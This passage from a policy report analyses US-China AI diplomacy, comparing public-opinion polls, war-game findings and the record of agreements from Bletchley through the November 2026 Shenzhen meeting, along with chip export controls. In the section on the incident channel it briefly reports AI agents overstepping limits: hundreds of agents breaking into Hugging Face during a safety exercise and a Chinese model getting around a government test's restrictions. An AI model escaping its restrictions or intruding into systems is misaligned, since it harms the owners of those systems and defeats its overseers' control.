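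| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is for the US to lead the world in AI | 43% extremely or very important |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead might pass to China | Majority for stricter rules |
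| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Whether to pause, slow, maintain or speed up development | 30% pause, 47% slow, 14% maintain, 5% speed up |

People asked whether American leadership is important can say yes without giving anything up for it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, yet 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead. Fox News asked people to choose between two options, but its question described one as careful and didn't mention any possible downside of caution. Swartz's question did include a downside, so it is better evidence that many voters would accept some risk of losing the lead.

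Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives offered. Most people accepted a pause in a poll that offered nothing milder, but fewer than a third wanted to stop in another poll that let them choose to slow down instead. The polls were almost a year apart, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. These views are compatible if China slows down too, which an agreement could require. Or people may want safety and victory without having thought about how to get both.

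None of the questions in the table has people compare a world in which both countries stop with one in which both race, so the answers cannot reveal a deadlock. An older poll of 1,040 Americans, conducted in June 2024 by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, came closer. Half wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, and 23% wanted it to build one as fast as possible to outpace China, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. The first option would stop every country, but through American power, and Beijing would have no reason to welcome it.

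Americans are also unsure which country leads in AI. In the Pew survey, 36% thought China was more advanced and only 12% thought the United States was, though American companies have the strongest public models. If the trade experiments are a guide, people who think their country is falling behind will be warier of a deal. Better information about who leads might make them less wary, but it could also strengthen the argument that the leader has more to lose from a ceiling.

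### Comparing American and Chinese opinion

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in the United States and China the same questions, which allows a fair comparison between the two countries. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States and 2,036 in China. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international. People's choices between the proposals in each pair show how much each feature matters to them.

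Across the seven countries, respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. This preference was strong in the United States but weaker and not statistically significant in China, although Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general. Respondents in the other five countries preferred international to national regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference.

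So people in the two leading AI powers were the least interested in international rules, as a theory of rivalry would predict. But someone who wants China to write its own AI law might still accept a narrow treaty with the United States. Respondents in China may also be reluctant to tell a pollster that they disagree with official policy.

Other surveys cover the Chinese public's views of the United States more generally. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, found that only 17% saw the United States as a friend in spring 2025, but a majority wanted Beijing to mix cooperation with containment. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Threat and Opportunity*, surveyed 1,428 people in summer 2025 and 2,506 more that winter. Respondents broadly agreed that the United States was a threat, but believed the two countries could still cooperate.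 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, in *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), also found that respondents thought Washington was trying to contain China but still supported trade with the United States. This looks more like a mixed-motive view than a zero-sum one, but these surveys provide little evidence about attitudes to data centres or inspectors.

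People who fear AI may still support its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries including the United States and China, asked about six military uses of AI. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw greater risks in AI supported these uses more. They may have wanted protection from an enemy's AI. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a greater fear of losing control favours a pause, but fear of what a rival might do with AI could make a government less willing to pause.

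Ordinary citizens do not negotiate treaties, but experiments on political elites have often produced effects similar to those on the public, so the trade results may be some guide to how leaders think. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with everyone else. This elite group put less emphasis on safety but did not differ on whether regulation should be national or international. The group is still very different from a government cabinet. The surveys of AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues cite measure views on the chance of catastrophe, not on whether to accept a limit alongside a rival.

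None of this work covers the Chinese decision-makers who would accept or refuse an AI limit. The surveys sampled the public, and party leaders or military planners might answer differently. Analysts also lack private records like those available for some older arms negotiations, so they rely on official statements and Beijing's actions.

### What players do in AI war games

Unlike surveys, war games require players to respond to events and to each other. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators reported that, in 43 games over four years, teams repeatedly reached international agreements but often had trouble keeping them robust. Cybersecurity often mattered, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. The facilitators concluded that races were destabilising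 and that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

That conclusion partly reflects the game's design. Under the rules, advanced AI can cause a catastrophe, so players have less reason to doubt the danger than a real government would. The facilitators' account suggests that rivals who recognise a danger can reach a deal and then have trouble keeping it. It doesn't show whether verification would have helped, because the facilitators did not compare games in which teams could inspect each other with games in which they could not.

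RAND's exercises involve people closer to government. Rich Girven of RAND reported in October 2025 that his team had run nine crisis scenarios 52 times, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Each session lasted two hours, and the total came to more than 1,400 player-hours, or roughly 13 players per session. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that each scenario is both an acute crisis for American security and a sign of where AI is heading, and that a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which players formed a mock committee of the president's senior security officials and recommended a response.

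Everyone on that committee advises Washington, so there is no Chinese team to accept an offer, reject it or cheat. The format can show whether American advisers would suggest cooperation and what they would want to know first, but not whether a deal would hold. The two-hour exercise is also too short to work out who may inspect what. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, based *AI National Security Scenarios* on a longer exercise, which it ran for a full day in spring 2025 with the office that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Officials took part, but Canada would not be a main party to a limit between China and the United States.

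Players also face no real consequences. This may make them more willing to gamble on a race that could destroy the world, but it may also make them more willing to trust a rival, since they lose only a game if the rival deceives them. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

A better test would randomly give some pairs of teams a way to inspect each other and leave others without one. If teams reached a lasting deal in 30% of games without inspections and 60% of games with them, researchers would need about 40 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. That total of about 80 games is almost twice the number the Intelligence Rising facilitators drew on. RAND's 52 runs averaged fewer than six per scenario.

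## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI for three years. They have endorsed some principles and promised to tell each other about dangerous incidents, but they have not limited the development of frontier AI. They often describe the same meeting differently, so it matters what each has put in writing.

### From Bletchley to Lima

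In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to work together to identify such risks and left each country to make its own rules. The declaration contains no restrictions, so there is no compliance to verify.

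The two governments had already expressed similar worries. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with his government, and China published a Global AI Governance Initiative calling for AI to always remain under human control. Both were probably sincere, but neither had to give anything up to sign the declaration.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts, American officials mentioned concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

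That November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House, they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a Vietnamese report on the meeting, notes that China's summary repeated the point. The leaders signed nothing, but the matching accounts are good evidence that both accepted the principle.

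In 2022, before the Lima meeting, the United States had publicly committed to keeping a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and its officials later urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. China had long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, which gives it less reason to let a machine make a rapid launch decision. Each government probably preferred human control whatever the other did, which would make this a shared interest in the strict sense. Neither can see inside the other's command system, but a state with nothing to gain from cheating needs little monitoring. If both governments already preferred human control, the Lima statement probably changed little.

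### Rival plans in July 2025

The Trump administration described AI as a contest. Its July 2025 AI plan, "Winning the Race", called for faster data centre construction, more exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of chip controls. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

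Three days after the American plan came out, China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. It called for common standards and help for poorer countries, and Li proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

Neither plan was an agreement, and neither limited its own country's most capable models. They are useful because they predate the 2026 talks. The American plan is fairly strong evidence that Washington valued its lead over China. The Chinese plan is harder to interpret, because a country that is behind benefits when methods circulate freely and export controls end. Beijing might have written the same plan whether it wanted to cooperate or to catch up.

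### The dialogue and the incident channel

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place in September, within the countries' existing trade negotiations. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the session.

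Later that month Xi went to Washington, and both governments published accounts of their agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI. Yet the White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's account also mentions a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two countries' armed forces, according to Mint's *US, China set up AI dialogue; operationalise boards of trade, investment*.

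The channel had no starting date when the leaders announced it. The governments also had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that before the channel could operate, each government would need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

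Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Models from both countries had recently escaped their limits. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, an American site that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British government test. If such an agent attacked a hospital or a power grid in the other country, the victim's government might mistake an accident for an act of war, which both sides would want to prevent.

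The two governments may still be reluctant to use the channel. A government that reports an incident reveals something about what its models can do and how its safeguards failed, which is a small version of the transparency-security trade-off. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer draws on China's handling of COVID-19 to suggest that Beijing might withhold information after a major incident. The arrangement resembles the lightly monitored agreements that Vaynman describes, in which wary states exchange some information alongside a promise of restraint, but it includes no such promise.

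Because the AI talks are held within the trade negotiations, they have senior leaders and a regular schedule, but they are also exposed to disputes over other subjects. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of US arms sales to Taiwan. A tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks in the same way.

A second session was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the session took place.

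### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

The two halves of Bessent's sentence describe different limits, one on any military decision and the other on major actions. Some warships have long carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor might react too slowly. If such guns used AI, a rule about any military decision could affect them, but a rule about major actions probably would not. Bessent did not say what counts as a major action.

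Trump gave a vaguer account the same day. He said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account of the meeting, has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely against safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The sentence covers AI in general, without mentioning armed forces, and presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two countries had agreed. The account also records a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship,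 and attributes several remarks to Trump, none about AI.

Xi had also said much the same before, at a conference in Shanghai in July and at the White House in September, and the phrase about human control goes back to China's 2023 initiative. He would probably have said it in Shenzhen whatever Trump offered.

Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, on the same day and issued a third document with him, a joint declaration. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. In one point, the leaders repeat that nobody can win a nuclear war and promise talks on reducing nuclear risks.

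VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirmed that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. China's account neither supports nor contradicts Bessent's version. The two leaders may have reached an oral understanding that Beijing chose not to publish, or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark into something more specific.

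When China accepted a principle about nuclear weapons at the 2024 Lima meeting, it included that principle in its own account. It also publicly reported the AI dialogue and the incident channel in September 2026. Its silence about military decisions in Shenzhen therefore suggests that it considered them less settled than Bessent did, though official summaries omit much of what leaders discuss.

### Chip controls in the same week

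On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they cannot buy. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

American controls had mainly covered chip shipments. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That many H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in about 39 days.

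Exporters must also keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can cover chips already installed in a data centre if the data centre later starts renting restricted amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The United States is restricting its rival rather than itself, and China has not consented, so this is not a verifiable limit as defined here. But an agreement would need similar records of where chips are and who uses them. The United States is building part of that system on its own to hold China back, which may make China less willing to hand over more of the same information. The records will also become less complete as China makes more of its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the best chips they are allowed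 to buy from Nvidia, while they tried to develop alternatives, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which also reports Xi's call for cooperation on safety. China has also begun to restrict its own technology. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies, many of them related to AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

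### Human control as a separate question

CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could cooperate with China on military AI while trying to win the AI race. He said the race, in which "we must stay ahead", was "very different" from the issue of human involvement in major military operations, which had "nothing to do with competition".

Bessent led the American side of the first AI dialogue, and his department also helped to produce the new chip rule. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* reports that Bessent told an audience in Washington in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", which is close to a zero-sum view. Two months later he announced an agreement with China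 on AI.

The United States and China probably agree that a machine should not start a nuclear war, but Washington, at least, is trying hard to win the race in frontier models. Neither "zero-sum" nor "shared interests" explains both the agreement in Lima and the chip rule, so it makes more sense to consider the evidence for each limit separately.

But Bessent's two parts are less separate than he suggested. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who says the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. Requiring a human to approve each decision slows the process. The delay hardly matters in planning an invasion, but it could be decisive in a battle between drones or missiles. Each side would then be better off if both kept humans involved, but would be tempted to remove them in a crisis, which is a mixed-motive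 situation.

Checking would also be difficult. A country under attack cannot tell whether an officer approved the strike, or whether that officer spent an hour on the decision or pressed a button to approve strikes every few seconds. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. An outside observer would have no good way to know whether such a command kept humans in charge of every major decision.

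Chinese officials have sometimes linked AI safety to competition. In Geneva they answered American concerns about AI with a complaint about American restrictions, though China's statements on AI from the Washington and Shenzhen summits contain no such complaint. The economist Cui Fan, quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thought Washington wanted to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. If Beijing insists on discussing safety and competition together, a deal on frontier AI may have to cover chip controls. That would make the negotiations harder, but would also give Washington something to offer.

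### How much common ground there is

Chinese regulators' written guidance is the best evidence of a common concern, because they published it at home and well before the 2026 summits. In September 2024 they issued a safety framework that did not rule out AI obtaining resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's abilities. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, thinks Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently.

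The *Cairo Review* essay criticizing the zero-sum view, the Tsinghua survey of Chinese opinion and the AI cartel proposal from Perry World House all suggest that cooperation is conceivable, but none shows that either government would accept a limit on its own models.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on American developers to pace frontier AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business also spoke in favour of moderating it. According to Schaefer's podcast, both Washington and Beijing rejected the idea. The state newspaper *China Daily* called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook". Schaefer thinks China takes the risk seriously but will not accept "the premise that its own progress is the problem".

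The National Institute for Public Policy objects that a slowdown would help China, while Chinese newspapers argue that it would help the United States because China would stay behind. The Soviet Union raised a similar objection to the missile freeze of 1964. The American and Chinese critics may have different terms in mind, since a pause that froze each country's position would favor the leader, while one that let the follower keep building would favor the follower. Disagreement over terms can block a deal even when both governments want one.

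Trump's statements point more clearly towards a deadlock. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. In November he said "whoever wins SI wins". He also said he would accept reasonable rules, but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", which is a plain example of the guns-and-butter problem.

These are public remarks, and leaders often exaggerate for an audience. The chip rule is stronger evidence because it costs American companies sales. Together, the remarks and the rule suggest that Washington would rather stay ahead of China than stop alongside it. They don't prove this, because nobody has publicly offered Washington an agreement in which both countries stop. The evidence about Beijing is thinner and mixed, so it does not yet support classifying China's interest in a ceiling.

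Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at about six and a half months, although it estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power. In Gan's model, which starts from a similar gap, a pause is possible but does not last long.

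### Wider efforts in late 2026

Other governments tried to draw up broader commitments in the same weeks. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits, as The Next Web reported that month. Neither the United States nor China signed.

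The United States joined nine other countries in a separate declaration on AI that month. When asked on 16 November whether the declaration would affect the Shenzhen meeting, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said countries should not form closed and exclusive circles, according to the Chinese news site 界面's *外交部* (2026).

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. His office said it would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Both proposals go further than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed, because they include some form of outside checking. Neither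 has an agreed text yet, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### Classifying the record

None of the meetings between the two powers produced a verifiable limit, or even a clear limit without checks.

| Occasion | Written text | What it restricts | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | One declaration, signed by both | Nothing | None | Declaration |
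| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate accounts with different complaints | Nothing | None | No agreement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Separate accounts that match | States a principle on nuclear launch decisions | None | Declaration |
| National plans, July 2025 | One from each country | Nothing | None | No agreement |
| Washington, September 2026 | Separate accounts that match except for the name | Nothing | Incident reports, on terms not yet settled | Declaration |
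| Shenzhen, November 2026 | None for the military promise | States a principle on military decisions, in Bessent's account | None | Oral declaration, reported by one side |

Lima is the closest to a limit, because a country that let a machine decide on a nuclear launch would clearly violate it. But the leaders affirmed a need for human control without promising to remove or forgo any particular system. Shenzhen would be more significant than Lima if Beijing confirmed Bessent's account, since military decisions in general matter more to the two countries' military competition than nuclear launches alone.

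The US-China record on AI is too short to test when great powers accept verifiable limits, and it includes no case in which the two countries did. Their leaders or officials discussed AI on at least seven occasions, including Trump's visit to Beijing and the first session of the AI dialogue. If each occasion had independently had a 20% chance of producing a verifiable limit, there would still be a 21% chance that none did. Even this calculation overstates how informative the record is, because neither government is known to have proposed a ceiling on frontier AI.

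The effects of interests also cannot be separated from those of verification in this record, because every successful item was one where the two governments' interests were close and the promise required little of them. Still, the two governments can keep endorsing human control while competing hard. They did so under Biden and again under Trump, and the chip rule did not stop them in November.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. At the end of November, Washington warned American companies that China might seize their assets if they complied with American export controls, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. If the two leaders still want an agreement on military AI, China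 could include the promise that Bessent described in its own written account of the Miami meeting.
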